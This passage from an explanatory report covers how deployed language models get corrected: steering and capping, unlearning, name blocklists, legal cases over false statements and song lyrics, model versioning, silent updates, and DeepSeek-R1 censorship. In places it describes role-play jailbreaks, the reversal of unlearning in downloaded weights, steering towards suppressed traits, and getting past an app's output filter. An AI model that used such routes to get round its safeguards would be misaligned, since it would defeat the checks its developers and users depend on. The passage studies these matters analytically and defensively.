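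*Persona Vectors* (2025), by researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme and elsewhere, automated this search. For a given trait, a language model wrote system prompts that encouraged or discouraged it, along with questions likely to bring it out. The researchers obtained directions for malice, sycophancy and the tendency to invent facts in two open-weight models with seven and eight billion weights. Adding a direction strengthened the trait, and subtracting it weakened the trait, even in models that had acquired it through fine-tuning on flawed examples. Strong subtraction also lowered the models' scores on a test of general knowledge.

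The researchers then reversed the procedure and added the unwanted direction during fine-tuning. Because steering already supplied the trait, training had to change the weights less to fit the flawed examples. Once the steering stopped, the models showed less of the trait, and they kept more of their general ability than models steered after training. This preventive steering affects the saved weights, so its effect lasts without further steering.

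*Capping* intervenes only when an activation goes beyond a limit. If *v* has length one, *h* · *v* measures how far the activations point in its direction, and a lower limit of *τ* gives

$$h' = h + \max(0,\; \tau - h \cdot v)\,v$$

Suppose this measure is 3 for one token and −1 for another. Adding 2*v* raises them to 5 and 1. Capping with a lower limit of 1 also raises the second token to 1 but leaves the first at 3, since it needed no correction. Capping therefore disturbs ordinary answers less, provided the limit is well chosen.

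In *The Assistant Axis* (January 2026), researchers working with Anthropic tested this idea. They recorded the activations of three open-weight models playing 275 characters and compared them with the activations behind ordinary assistant answers. The difference gave a direction that measures how closely a model keeps to its usual role. The models stayed near that role in coding conversations but tended to drift away from it in emotional conversations and discussions of their own nature.

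Setting a minimum for this measure roughly halved harmful answers to jailbreaks that relied on role play, and scores on tests of general ability hardly changed. This is a better balance than strong steering achieved in *Persona Vectors*, but the two experiments used different models and targeted different faults. The minimum keeps the model in its usual role and does nothing about harmful requests that the model would answer in that role.

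Some researchers use a similar technique for unlearning. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) uses a *sparse autoencoder*, a separate network that breaks activations down into many features, some of which correspond to recognisable subjects. Under certain conditions, software holds the features linked to hazardous knowledge at a set value. The paper argues that this is easier to interpret than RMU, where it is hard to tell what the weight changes do. But the knowledge stays in the weights, so removing the software makes it available again.

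### Use in products and access

Activation steering has the clearest record of use in a commercial product. In May 2024, Anthropic strongly amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in a version of Claude 3 Sonnet and let visitors to its website talk to the resulting model, "Golden Gate Claude". The model brought up the bridge in answers to almost any question. The demonstration lasted about a day, and it doesn't show that steering is reliable enough to serve as a permanent safeguard. There is no comparably clear public record of a company using ROME or RMU to correct a model it sells.

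The computing required is unlikely to be the main obstacle, at least for editing and steering. Afdideh and colleagues note that both can change a model's behaviour substantially with negligible computing. Unreliability is a more plausible obstacle, since a company that can add a sentence to a system prompt has little reason to risk an edit that may disturb other answers.

An ordinary API customer such as the bank cannot steer the model, and cannot use editing or unlearning either, because those two methods require replacing the weights. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can use all three methods, and can also reverse them or steer the model towards the behaviour its maker tried to suppress.

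Anyone who downloads edited or unlearned weights gets the change with them. To run a copy of a steered model, they also need the steering direction, the strength or limit, and software that applies them.

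## Names and song lyrics: blocking an output or removing its source

In late November 2024, when people asked ChatGPT "Who is David Mayer?", it began to answer, then stopped and replaced the text with an error message, according to an article in the AI Incident Database. Users found five more names that had the same effect: Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza. The programmer Simon Willison (2024) noted that the fault affected only ChatGPT and that OpenAI's API could still produce the names. OpenAI had therefore almost certainly added a filter to ChatGPT without changing the model's weights.

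OpenAI first said that ChatGPT might withhold some information about people to protect their privacy. It later said that one of its tools had flagged "David Mayer" by mistake, and it unblocked that name. The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* reported that the other names stayed blocked for the time being.

Two of the names have a clear link to earlier complaints. ChatGPT had falsely described Hood, an Australian mayor, as a criminal in a bribery case, and he settled with OpenAI out of court, according to Willison. Turley, an American law professor, had written about a sexual harassment accusation that ChatGPT invented against him. Mind Matters suggested only that Zittrain, who has spoken about the "right to be forgotten", and Scorza, a board member of Italy's data protection authority, might have asked for restrictions. Suing OpenAI did not automatically put someone on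 the list. Mark Walters had sued for defamation in 2023, but ChatGPT wrote his name normally when reporters tried it, according to their article in the AI Incident Database.

### What OpenAI does with a request for correction

OpenAI explained its procedure for complaints about false personal information to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada and three provincial regulators, who published a joint report in May 2026. The company first checks that the information belongs to the person complaining, that ChatGPT produces it, and that it is wrong. It may then try to correct the model by fine-tuning. If that fails, it adds the person's verified details, such as a name, to a blocklist. Filters check questions and answers against this list.

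Blocking a name also blocks true statements about that person and about everyone else with the same name. OpenAI does not correct or block information that it can't tie to the person asking, so someone with a common name may get no help. OpenAI may also refuse to remove information about public figures, and it generally treats people as public figures if they have a Wikipedia page.

OpenAI has since added two narrower measures. It can block a single detail about a public figure and let ChatGPT answer other questions about them. It can also prompt the model to search the web before it answers a question about someone who has asked for a correction. The search adds text to the model's context but leaves its weights unchanged. In OpenAI's test on short biographies, GPT-5 Thinking had an error rate of 3.7 percent without web access and 1.0 percent with it. The test covered notable people, so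 it is weak evidence that searching reduces errors about private people who have little information about them online.

OpenAI told the regulators that deleting personal data from the weights is not currently feasible. Training adjusts billions of weights repeatedly, each adjustment depends on the earlier ones, and the company has no record of which text changed which weight. OpenAI therefore handles deletion requests by blocking the information in ChatGPT's answers and filtering it out of future training runs. The regulators accepted that it may be almost impossible to guarantee that a false statement will never reappear.

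The regulators disagreed about whether these measures were enough. The federal commissioner considered the complaint conditionally resolved. His office's *Backgrounder* notes that OpenAI had retired its older models and trained the current ones with a tool that masks personal information. The regulators of British Columbia and Alberta left their cases unresolved because OpenAI had trained its models on scraped data without the consent their laws require and could not obtain it afterwards, according to PPC Land's *Canadian regulators find ChatGPT privacy rules broken from the start* (2026). An output filter cannot fix that problem, because it lies in how OpenAI got the data.

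### False statements and the right to correction

The Vienna-based privacy organisation noyb has asked European regulators for more than a filter. It filed its first complaint in Austria in April 2024 on behalf of a public figure whose birthday ChatGPT repeatedly got wrong. According to The Star's *OpenAI's ChatGPT targeted in Austrian privacy complaint* (2024), noyb said that OpenAI had refused to correct or erase the date on the grounds that correction was impossible. noyb added that OpenAI could block answers about the man only by also suppressing other information about him.

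The second case concerns Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who is not a public figure. When he asked ChatGPT who he was, it answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder the third and received a 21-year prison sentence. ChatGPT had invented the crime, but it got his home town and the number of his sons right. noyb's *Complaint* (2025) asked the Norwegian regulator to order OpenAI to delete the false output and fine-tune the model until it gave accurate results about him. It also asked for a temporary restriction on the use of his data and suggested a fine.

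By the time noyb filed its complaint, ChatGPT had begun to search the web and no longer called Holmen a murderer. noyb maintained that the false information remained in the system (Dawn, 2025), but the weights may never have contained it. If no text in the training data accused Holmen of murder, the model may have generated the story from general patterns because the question gave it little information. Deleting a stored item would not fix this, and without web search the same model might generate a different false story. OpenAI could fine-tune the model to say that it doesn't know who Holmen is, but would have to check that it still says so when the question is worded differently.

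OpenAI said it was reviewing the case and looking for ways to reduce such errors, according to The Decoder. Both complaints have moved to Ireland's Data Protection Commission. noyb's case list, *Artificial Intelligence*, still showed the first as pending in late October 2026, and noyb listed Holmen's as pending about a month later.

The Irish regulator closed a different complaint without deciding whether OpenAI had to change an existing model. According to the Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution for the Purpose of EDPB Guidelines 06/2022* (2025), someone had asked OpenAI for all their personal data that it had used in training. OpenAI replied that it had no index of people in its training data. It could search for a specific identifier, but did not find the person's email address. It promised to filter their verified data out of future training runs and not to train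 on their account. The person did not answer the regulator's last letter, so the regulator treated the complaint as withdrawn.

A court can forbid a false statement without deciding what the model's weights contain. In May 2026, the Munich Regional Court held that a search engine's operator is directly liable for untrue claims about companies in its AI-written overviews, because the overviews are the operator's own content (LG München I, 2026). The operator could comply by blocking the claim without changing the model.

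### Song lyrics as probabilities

The same court had gone further in November 2025, when it ruled on the contents of the weights. GEMA, which manages music rights for songwriters and publishers in Germany, had sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs. GPT-4 and GPT-4o could reproduce the lyrics, at least in part, in response to simple prompts.

A model can reproduce a text without storing it as a row of letters. The probability that it writes a particular text of *n* tokens is the product of the probabilities of each token:

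$$P = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p(x_t \mid c,\, x_1, \dots, x_{t-1};\, w)$$

Here *x*ₜ is the token at position *t*, *c* is the context before the text begins and *w* is the weights. Suppose a lyric has 100 tokens. A model that gives each correct token a probability of 99 percent will write the whole lyric about 37 percent of the time. If the probability is 50 percent for each token, the chance is less than one in 10³⁰. So when a model writes out a long lyric, it is unlikely to be a coincidence.

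The court reasoned similarly but did not use the formula. According to PwC's *LG München*, it compared the lyrics in the training data with ChatGPT's answers and ruled out chance because the texts were too long and complex. Translated passages in datenrecht.ch's *LG München* show that the court was convinced the lyrics were in the model. EU copyright law covers copies made by any means and in any form, so the court did not think it mattered that the weights express the lyrics only as probabilities.

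OpenAI relied on an exception that lets people copy works to analyse them automatically. *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction* (Meese, 2025) explains that the court applied this exception to the preparation of training data but not to lyrics that remain in the trained model. Such copies no longer serve analysis, and they interfere with the songwriters' ability to earn money from their work. The court also held OpenAI responsible for the lyrics in ChatGPT's answers. According to the judgment's headnotes in Gesetze Bayern (2025), the Bavarian state's legal database, a user who provokes an infringing answer may be responsible instead, but simple prompts are not enough to shift responsibility to the user.

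The court's order, published in Gesetze Bayern, bars OpenAI from storing the lyrics in language models without GEMA's consent and sets a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. The case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* describes the order as covering reproduction of the lyrics and their storage on infrastructure in Germany. OpenAI also owes damages, but the court left the amount for later proceedings.

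A filter could keep the lyrics out of ChatGPT's answers, but it would leave the copies that the court found in the weights. To comply with the whole order, OpenAI would have to change the weights, get a licence or stop keeping such models on German servers. An appeal is pending at the Munich Higher Regional Court. Both sides had suggested asking the EU's Court of Justice about the underlying European law. The regional court declined, but the question may still reach that court. The law professor Achim Förster (2026) noted in a lecture that some legal scholars agree with the regional court about copies in the model.

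The appeal may still be pending when OpenAI retires the last dated versions of GPT-4o in January 2027. But a successor trained on the same lyrics could memorise them too.

### An English judgment and an American agreement

A week before the Munich ruling, the High Court in London decided Getty Images v Stability AI, a case about the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty, a photo agency, had dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain. It had also dropped its claim about the images users generated, partly because Stability had blocked the prompts that produced them. In its remaining copyright claim, Getty argued that the model's weights, which people in Britain could download, were an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the country.

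Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that an intangible thing such as a file of weights could be an infringing copy. She rejected the claim because Stable Diffusion's weights had never stored or reproduced Getty's photographs. Getty received permission to appeal.

The two judgments conflict less than their results suggest. Getty argued that training would have infringed copyright if Stability had done it in Britain, but did not contend that the weights contained its pictures. The Munich court had evidence that OpenAI's models could reproduce particular lyrics. If an English court had the same evidence about a language model, the judgment in Getty would not settle the case.

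In July 2026, the Munich court (LG München I) issued an order that also covers training abroad, forbidding the maker of an AI music generator to copy a set of musical works in the United States to train its model. The case is very probably GEMA's suit against Suno, an American company. An order against training affects the next model a company builds, but copies of the existing model can keep running.

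In the United States, Concord, Universal and other music publishers sued Anthropic in 2023 because Claude reproduced their lyrics. An agreement approved by a federal judge in January 2025 settled part of the dispute. Anthropic promised to keep its existing guardrails against such output and to apply similar ones to future models and products. If a publisher finds that Claude still produces protected lyrics, it can notify Anthropic, which must investigate and respond.

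The agreement did not require Anthropic to remove anything from Claude's weights, and the dispute over training continued. In March 2025 the judge refused to ban the company from training on the publishers' lyrics during the case. The agreement suits a model that Anthropic offers only as a service, but it would protect publishers far less if anyone could download Claude.

### When a privacy regulator can demand deletion

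For personal data, the nearest equivalent to the Munich ruling is Opinion 28/2024 of the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators. The board concluded in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract training data about a person from the weights or obtain it through prompts. Regulators must consider all the means somebody is reasonably likely to use.

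A model that fails this test legally contains personal data, so privacy law applies to the model as well as to the data behind it. If the developer used the data unlawfully, a regulator can impose a fine, temporarily restrict the model's use or order the developer to erase the data concerned. If erasure is not possible, the regulator can order the deletion of the whole training set or the model itself, if that is proportionate. It should consider less drastic fixes, such as retraining. The EU's AI Act contains separate powers to restrict or withdraw a model.

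The opinion also covers companies that deploy a model somebody else built. They should check whether the developer broke the law when it trained the model, and a regulator may take a poor check into account. This gives the holder of a copy a legal reason to stop using it, although nobody can delete the copy remotely.

The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, has already made companies delete models. Its 2021 settlement with Everalbum, a photo storage company that had misled users about its face recognition feature, required Everalbum to delete face recognition models built with users' photographs. In 2022, the company formerly known as Weight Watchers had to destroy algorithms developed with data that its Kurbo app had collected from children without their parents' permission. Under a 2023 settlement, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, which had used face recognition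 to look for shoplifters, had to delete images and anything developed from them, and to tell other companies that had received the material to do the same.

No publicly known deletion order covers a general-purpose language model. The models covered by such orders each did one job for one company. Deleting a large language model would shut down every product that depends on it and destroy an investment of perhaps $100 million, over data that may be a tiny part of the training set. This makes such an order less likely, though not legally impossible. But deletion is the only remedy that doesn't require anyone to work out what is left in the weights.

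The remedies also differ in what happens to copies on other companies' machines:

| Remedy | What it changes | Copies held by others |
|---|---|---|
| Name filter or web search in ChatGPT | Outputs | No effect, and API customers still get the model without them |
| Filtering someone's data out of future training | Weights of later models | No effect on copies of existing models |
| Fine-tuning or unlearning | Weights | No effect until the holder installs the new weights |
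| The GEMA order | Outputs, and either weights or access in Germany | Binds OpenAI, so GEMA would need a new claim against another holder |
| The Concord agreement | Outputs | Binds only Anthropic |
| Deleting the model | Access, because the company no longer has the weights | Copies keep running unless their holders delete them too |

### Does unlearning satisfy the law?

*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024), by Cooper, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, argues that unlearning does not by itself deliver what the law asks for. People use the word for two different aims, removing information from the weights and keeping it out of the answers, and achieving one does not guarantee the other. Unlearning alone may therefore not give noyb and GEMA the remedy they need, even though it changes the weights without destroying the model.

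If a company removes every picture of Spider-Man from its training data and retrains the model, the model can still combine what it learned about red costumes, webs and comic books, and a user can supply the missing details in the prompt. The model may therefore still produce a picture that infringes copyright, even though the removal succeeded. A name filter, by contrast, changes the model's answers without changing its weights.

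It is also hard to say what a company should remove, because facts about one person appear in texts that other people wrote, and fans quote songs in reviews and forum posts. Whether an answer infringes copyright can depend on how closely it resembles the original and how someone uses the answer. Cooper and colleagues point out that no change to the weights can settle such questions in advance.

The best reply is that the law often requires less than perfect removal. The accuracy rule that noyb relies on requires "every reasonable step", and the European board's test depends on what people are reasonably likely to extract. Canada's federal commissioner accepted a combination of imperfect measures. The Munich court found copies in the model because the lyrics were reproducible, so if OpenAI made reproducing them impossible, it could argue that the copies were gone. Cooper and colleagues still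 treat unlearning as one tool among several.

This reply is sound, but it depends on a demanding test. Suppose unlearning lowers the probability of each token in the 100-token lyric from 99 to 90 percent. The model would then write the full lyric about once in 38,000 attempts, so a few hundred trial prompts would probably not produce it. But each correct token is still the most likely one, so software that always picks the most likely token would print the full lyric.

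How well unlearning works also depends on who has the weights. A customer who can only send prompts to a hosted model may have no practical way to recover an unlearned lyric. Someone who downloads the weights can train them further, which is how Deeb and Roger recovered most of the supposedly unlearned facts in their experiments. A regulator could therefore reasonably accept unlearning for a model that stays on the provider's servers but reject it for one whose weights are public.

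## Hosted models: how updates reach the products built on them

A model kept on company servers is easier to correct than one that anyone can download, but a correction still does not reach every product at once. Providers run several versions of a model at the same time, and hosts such as Amazon and Microsoft run copies on their own clouds. The version that handles a request depends on the model name in the product's software and on which company's servers receive the request.

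### Snapshots and aliases

Some model names refer to a *snapshot*, one fixed version of a model, such as OpenAI's gpt-5-2025-08-07. Others are *aliases*, which the provider can switch to a newer snapshot without any change in the customer's code. The flattering version of GPT-4o probably reached other companies' products through an alias, "chatgpt-4o-latest".

One alias can refer to many successive versions of a model. The Chinese company DeepSeek has offered a model called "deepseek-chat" since May 2024, and *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) found from the company's release notes that the name covered ten releases over nineteen months. DeepSeek announced these changes, but a product using the alias would have switched to each new model whether or not its developer read the notes.

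Developers can't always recognise an alias by its name, so they have to check the documentation. Since Claude 4.6, Anthropic's snapshot names have had no date, though each still refers to one fixed version. Groq, a host, automatically redirects requests for some older Llama models to newer ones.

A snapshot name fixes the weights, but the provider can still change the filters around them or the software that runs them. The provider also decides when to retire the snapshot, and companies that host the model set their own retirement dates. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, committed to keeping one Claude model until at least 16 October 2026, a year after its launch there. The commitment includes at least six months in a "legacy" stage before shutdown, according to AWS's *Claude Haiku 4.5*. Customers must test newer versions and switch to them themselves, according to AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*.

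### One correction in three products

Suppose a provider finds that its model gives wrong advice about cancelling bank transfers. It trains new weights and releases them as a new snapshot on 1 March. A bank's assistant calls the model by an alias, an insurer uses the old snapshot, and a school uses the old snapshot through a hosting service.

The provider moves the alias to the new snapshot on 8 March. The bank's assistant gives the right advice from that day, without anyone at the bank doing anything. The host adds the new snapshot on 22 March, and the school changes the name in its software two weeks later. The insurer wants to test the new version first, so it waits until 1 June to switch. If it forgot to switch, its product would keep the fault until the provider retired the old snapshot, and might then stop working.

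These dates are invented, and the order would be different if the provider had corrected the fault in another way:

| Correction | Bank, using an alias | Insurer, using a snapshot | School, using a host |
|---|---|---|---|
| New weights | When the provider moves the alias | When the insurer changes the name in its software | After the host adds the new version and the school switches to it |
| Filter on the provider's own servers | As soon as the provider turns it on | At the same time, if the provider applies it to older versions | Only if the host's service also runs it |
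| Repair to the software that runs the model | When the provider has updated its servers | At the same time as the bank | When the servers behind the host's service have it too |
| New system prompt in the provider's own chatbot | Never | Never | Never |

A filter can thus reach the insurer months before new weights do, even though it does less to the model.

### The same model on different clouds

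A host may continue to offer a model after its provider retires it. Anthropic removed Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, while Amazon listed 10 September as the end date for its copy, 143 days later. Abraham and Bucknall published this comparison in August, when Amazon's shutdown was still only planned. For one of Cohere's models, the gap between the two companies' dates was about eleven months. If a serious fault had prompted either retirement, Amazon's customers could have kept using the faulty model until Amazon's end date.

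Hosts may also change the software around the model. Microsoft's Azure applies content filters by default that OpenAI's own API does not have. A user can therefore get an answer from GPT-5 through one service but not the other, even though both run the same weights.

Hosts also differ in the precision at which they store the weights. Together AI discloses that it runs OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in the MXFP4 format, which uses about four bits per weight. Groq runs the same model without disclosing its precision. Of the seven hosts that Abraham and Bucknall examined, only Together AI published the precision for each model. Rounding can erase small changes to the weights, as the unlearning experiments showed, so a provider's small correction could in principle survive at one host and disappear at another.

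### What outsiders can check

These examples come from the Silent Updates Scorecard, which covers nine providers and seven hosts. Abraham and Bucknall define a silent update as a change in a system's behaviour that the company does not publicly tie to a named version and date. The scorecard has 29 questions on topics such as version names, lists of changes, retirement notice and safety reports, plus four more for hosts. The answers are based on more than 270 pieces of evidence from public documents and ordinary API access.

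One person scored all the companies. A co-author then checked whether the evidence supported each score, but did not score the companies independently, so it is unknown how closely two raters would agree.

The providers scored between 8 (Meta) and 23 (OpenAI) out of 37 points, with an average of 16.4. The paper describes Cohere as the highest-scoring provider, which is true only by percentage. Cohere scored 22 points, but two questions about chatbots did not apply to it, so its score was 62.9 percent, compared with 62.2 for OpenAI. Meta's score is hard to interpret because its API was open only to a limited group for part of the study.

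The totals also mix unlike things. Most questions are worth one point, but a long notice period before retirement can earn three. The individual answers are more informative:

| What the provider offers | Providers, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Model names with a date or version | 9 |
| Published safety measurements | 7 |
| Documented way to stay on a fixed snapshot | 5 |
| Public list of the snapshot behind each alias | 2 |
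| Safety report that names the exact snapshot tested | 1, in part |
| Way for an outsider to verify that the system in use is the one tested | 0 |

A date in a model's name does not guarantee that the version will stay the same, since only five of the nine providers document such a guarantee. Eight providers publish lists of changes, but by the paper's coding only three describe changes in the behaviour of existing models. The paper's text gives this figure as four, so one of the two numbers is wrong.

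OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5 shows why the last two rows of the table matter. It gives detailed results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main" but does not link either name to a dated snapshot that customers can call. Someone who tests gpt-5-2025-08-07 and gets worse results than those reported cannot tell whether the model has changed or was never the one in the report. Anthropic came closest to providing this link, because its report on Claude Opus 4.7 states that it tested the final released snapshot, though some of the figures on dangerous abilities are the highest results from several internal versions.

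Even if a report gave the model's exact name, outsiders would still have to take the provider's word for it, because the provider supplies the model name returned with each answer. Replicate, a host, identifies each version by a *hash*, a code computed from the version's contents that changes if they change. Abraham and Bucknall consider this the strongest identification in their sample. A customer can use the hash to request the exact version it tested, but still has to trust Replicate to run that version.

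Outsiders can test a model's behaviour instead, but the contracts may not allow this. Abraham and Bucknall count six of the nine providers as restricting benchmarking. Only Cohere's terms mention it explicitly. The other five forbid using the service to build competing products, which may or may not cover a comparison test. Competitors, at least, risk losing access. Anthropic cut off OpenAI under such a clause in July 2025, and press reports named benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns.

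A low score means that outsiders would have trouble finding out if a company made hidden changes. Abraham and Bucknall stress that it is not evidence that the company makes them. They also propose rules for when a provider must disclose a change.

### Different answers from the same weights

In August and September 2025, many Claude users received worse answers although Anthropic had not planned any change to the models. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traced the trouble to three faults in the software and servers that run Claude.

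The first problem began on 5 August, when software sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer texts. At first it affected 0.8 percent of the model's requests. On 29 August a routine change in how Anthropic spread work across its servers made it much more common, and it affected 16 percent in the worst hour, on 31 August. Once a user's message had gone to a wrong server, the next one was likely to go there too, so some users got many bad answers and others got none. About 30 percent of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server.

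On 25 August, a faulty setting on some of Anthropic's servers began to give high probabilities to tokens that made no sense in context. The answer to an English question might contain a Thai word, and code could contain obvious errors.

The third fault was in the step that picks a token after the model has computed the probabilities. Anthropic's software did some of this arithmetic with 16-bit numbers and some with 32-bit numbers, so two parts of the program could identify different tokens as the most likely. As a result, the program sometimes dropped the most likely token and picked another. Engineers added a workaround in December 2024 and replaced it in late August 2025 with what they believed was a proper repair. But the workaround had also been hiding an error in a shortcut for finding the most likely tokens, and once the workaround was gone, the shortcut sometimes returned completely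 wrong results.

The effects depended on where customers bought Claude. The faults in token probabilities and token selection affected only Anthropic's own service. The routing fault peaked at 0.18 percent of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud and stayed below 0.0004 percent on Google's. Anthropic began installing the routing repair on 4 September. It gave 16 September as the completion date for its own service and Google's, and 18 September for Amazon's.

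Anthropic took weeks to find the causes. Its regular tests missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake, and its privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. The three faults also overlapped, so the complaints seemed to contradict one another. On 12 September, Anthropic announced in *Model output quality* (2025), a log of notices to users, that it had found the causes and taken steps against each. The routing repair took several more days to complete.

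A fixed snapshot would very probably not have protected a customer from any of these problems, because it keeps the weights unchanged and the weights were not the cause. Anthropic has since switched to an exact method of finding the most likely tokens and promised to test answer quality continuously on the servers that customers use.

### Automatic updates or a fixed version

Developers had reason to want fixed versions long before these faults. In 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June answers of GPT-4, a model now of only historical interest. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) recounts that the share of GPT-4's code that ran exactly as written fell from 52 to 10 percent. A change in formatting can cause such a drop as easily as worse programming, but a product that runs the code automatically fails either way.

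Because the bank uses an alias, it receives every repair and every new fault as soon as the provider moves the name. The insurer's snapshot avoids new faults in the weights but keeps the old ones, in the example for almost three months longer than the bank. Which is worse depends on the product. A three-month wait for a correction is hard to justify if the model gives dangerous medical advice, but a program that needs the model's answers in an exact format may stop working overnight after an unannounced change.

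A customer can get part of both advantages by waiting a short time before adopting each new version. OpenAI began to roll back its flattering version of GPT-4o four days after release, so a customer that waited a week would have avoided it. But a week's wait doesn't protect against faults that take a month to discover or faults outside the weights.

Staying on a snapshot for as long as possible also makes it harder to tell which release caused a problem when something breaks after an upgrade. If a provider releases new versions as often as DeepSeek did, a customer that moves once a year takes in about six releases at once.

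### Testing an update before adopting it

Providers also test updates, but for their own purposes. *LLM Post-Training as Brownfield Maintenance* (Rajbahadur, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2026) describes how an industrial team improved the programming skills of a model already in use. The team replaced about 1.5 percent of the code examples in its fine-tuning data. It would ship the new version only if two programming scores rose and neither of two mathematics scores fell by more than one point.

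In a controlled experiment with a smaller set of new examples, the programming scores rose by 2.6 and 6.1 points, and the mathematics scores stayed within the limit. The researchers ran each programming test 16 times, because a single run can make a useless change look like an improvement. However, a mathematics test would not show whether the new model had started adding a friendly sentence before data that a customer's program has to read.

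Chishti and colleagues therefore want customers to run their own tests. A company would first write down its product's measurable requirements for the model. It would then group its test questions by the kind of damage a failure could do, and check each group separately so that an improvement in one could not hide a decline in another. If any group fell below its limit, the company would hold back the update until somebody had reviewed it. For a programming assistant, the limits might be 95 percent of database tests passed, every data file in the correct format and no security violations.

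In a test of the idea with 25 prompts on seven Claude models, password and database functions were mostly stable, but tasks that required a strict data format often broke from one model to the next. Sonnet 4 once wrote JavaScript when the task required Python, and Opus 4.5 wrapped its results in information that nobody had requested.

The trial gives only weak support for the method. The researchers entered the prompts by hand on Claude's website, ran each three to five times, and reported examples instead of failure rates. One database function from Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next day, which they took as a sign of a silent change. The difference could equally be chance, because the website doesn't let users control the randomness or choose an exact snapshot. The researchers set their pass limits by intuition and acknowledge that nobody yet knows how many runs are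 enough.

A company can hold back an update only if the old version remains available. If its product uses an alias, tests can still detect a problem, but by then customers are already using the new model.

### Certifying what an update changed

A customer cannot write a test for every answer that an update might affect. Usama and Qadir (2026), in *Where Did the Update Go?*, propose that the developer state before training which kind of request the update is meant to change, and publish a hash of this statement so that nobody can alter it later. Afterwards, a tester gives the old and new models the same requests and counts how often their decisions differ outside the declared area. This share is the *leakage*, λ:

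$$\lambda = P(\text{new decision} \ne \text{old decision} \mid \text{request outside the declared area})$$

The tester doesn't need to know the right answers. It is also not enough to measure how much the model changed overall, because a useful update is supposed to change something. If a share *m* of all requests falls inside the declared area, and the update changes a share λ_in of the decisions there, the total share of changed decisions is

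$$\varphi = m\,\lambda_{\text{in}} + (1-m)\,\lambda$$

In one experiment, Usama and Qadir fine-tuned a seven-billion-weight Qwen model on medical questions. In their multiple-choice test, 18.4 percent of the questions were medical. The update changed 22.1 percent of the answers to those questions and 9.9 percent of the answers to the rest, so about two thirds of the changed answers were outside medicine. Accuracy outside medicine rose by only 1.1 points, so a standard benchmark would hardly have shown the changes there, even though 7.7 percent of the answers switched between right and wrong.

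Another update taught the same model to file science and technology news under business. It also changed 21.8 percent of decisions on unrelated questions. In the training examples, "business" was always option C, and the model had partly learned to choose C. Shuffling the options reduced that share to 7.9 percent.

A tester can certify low leakage with few requests. If the true leakage were 2 percent, the chance of seeing no change in *n* requests would be 0.98ⁿ, which falls below 5 percent at 149 requests. Usama and Qadir's procedures need more because they let the tester check the results throughout and stop at any time. They require 172 or 451 requests, depending on whether the tester fixes the tolerance in advance. Certifying an update that leaks a little takes more requests.

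None of the ordinary fine-tuning updates with adapters on the two main models qualified for a certificate, even at a limit of 5 percent. The researchers then added a penalty for departing from the old model's answers, similar to the one in the reinforcement-learning formula for GPT-4o. They applied it to ordinary requests in the same format as the product's traffic, whereas the usual penalty covers only the training prompts. At the strongest setting, leakage fell from 9.9 to 1.4 percent for the medical update and from 21.8 to 1.1 percent for the news rule. Both updates then qualified for a certificate, and the result held on questions the researchers had kept back until the end. The penalty also reduced an already small gain on a larger set of medical questions, from 2.8 points to between 1.5 and 2.2.

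With this penalty in place, changing a set of facts in the Qwen model caused only 5.3 percent leakage overall, but it changed about 90 percent of the answers to closely related questions, a serious failure that the average does not show. Small leaks also add up over several updates. After four updates in a row, the model's decisions outside all the declared areas differed from the original's in 19 percent of cases without the penalty and 4.3 percent with it.

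The method fails for open conversation. Servers process requests in groups, and the size of a group slightly affects how numbers are rounded. In a long answer, one different token can change the rest of the text. When Usama and Qadir ran the unchanged Qwen model again with a different group size, another language model judged that 21 percent of its answers had changed in substance. For a Llama model, the figure was 11 percent. Nobody has checked these judgements against human ones, but with so much variation in an unchanged model, the method could not certify any update. The bank could use it for software that sorts customers' messages into fixed categories, but not for the replies its assistant writes.

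## DeepSeek-R1: changing a model whose weights are public

DeepSeek, an AI company based in Hangzhou, published the weights of R1 in January 2025. R1 is a *reasoning model*, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Its MIT licence lets anyone run, change and sell copies without asking DeepSeek, whereas customers who use a hosted model depend on its provider for every new version. Hugging Face's *One Year Since the “DeepSeek Moment”* (2026) traces much of the following year's progress in Chinese open-source AI to this release.

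DeepSeek did not publish R1's training data, so nobody else can repeat the training exactly (Fortune, 2025). R1's 671 billion weights take up about 1.3 terabytes at 16 bits each, far too much for an ordinary computer, so many people use it through a hosting service. DeepSeek also released six smaller models that it had trained on R1's answers.

### Filters in the app and training in the weights

Users soon noticed that R1 avoided questions about Chinese politics. In *Here's How DeepSeek Censorship Actually Works* (2025), Wired compared DeepSeek's own app with two other copies of R1, one hosted by Together AI and one running on a Wired computer. In the app, R1 began a long answer about the treatment of Chinese journalists, and then a short refusal replaced the text. This is typical of an output filter, and running R1 outside the app avoided it. But the copies outside the app also showed political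 bias, which must have come from the weights.

Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) studied this second source in detail in *R1dacted*. They wanted questions that R1 avoids and other models answer. An existing collection of 1,156 prompts was poorly suited to this, since OpenAI's o3-mini-high also refused about 83 percent of them, mostly because the requests were harmful. They instead drew up 96 sensitive topics from 1,965 articles that had disappeared from the Chinese internet. They gathered questions on these topics from Twitter, Reddit and a language model, and discarded any that one of three other models flagged as unsafe. Of the rest, they kept the 10,030 that R1 censored.

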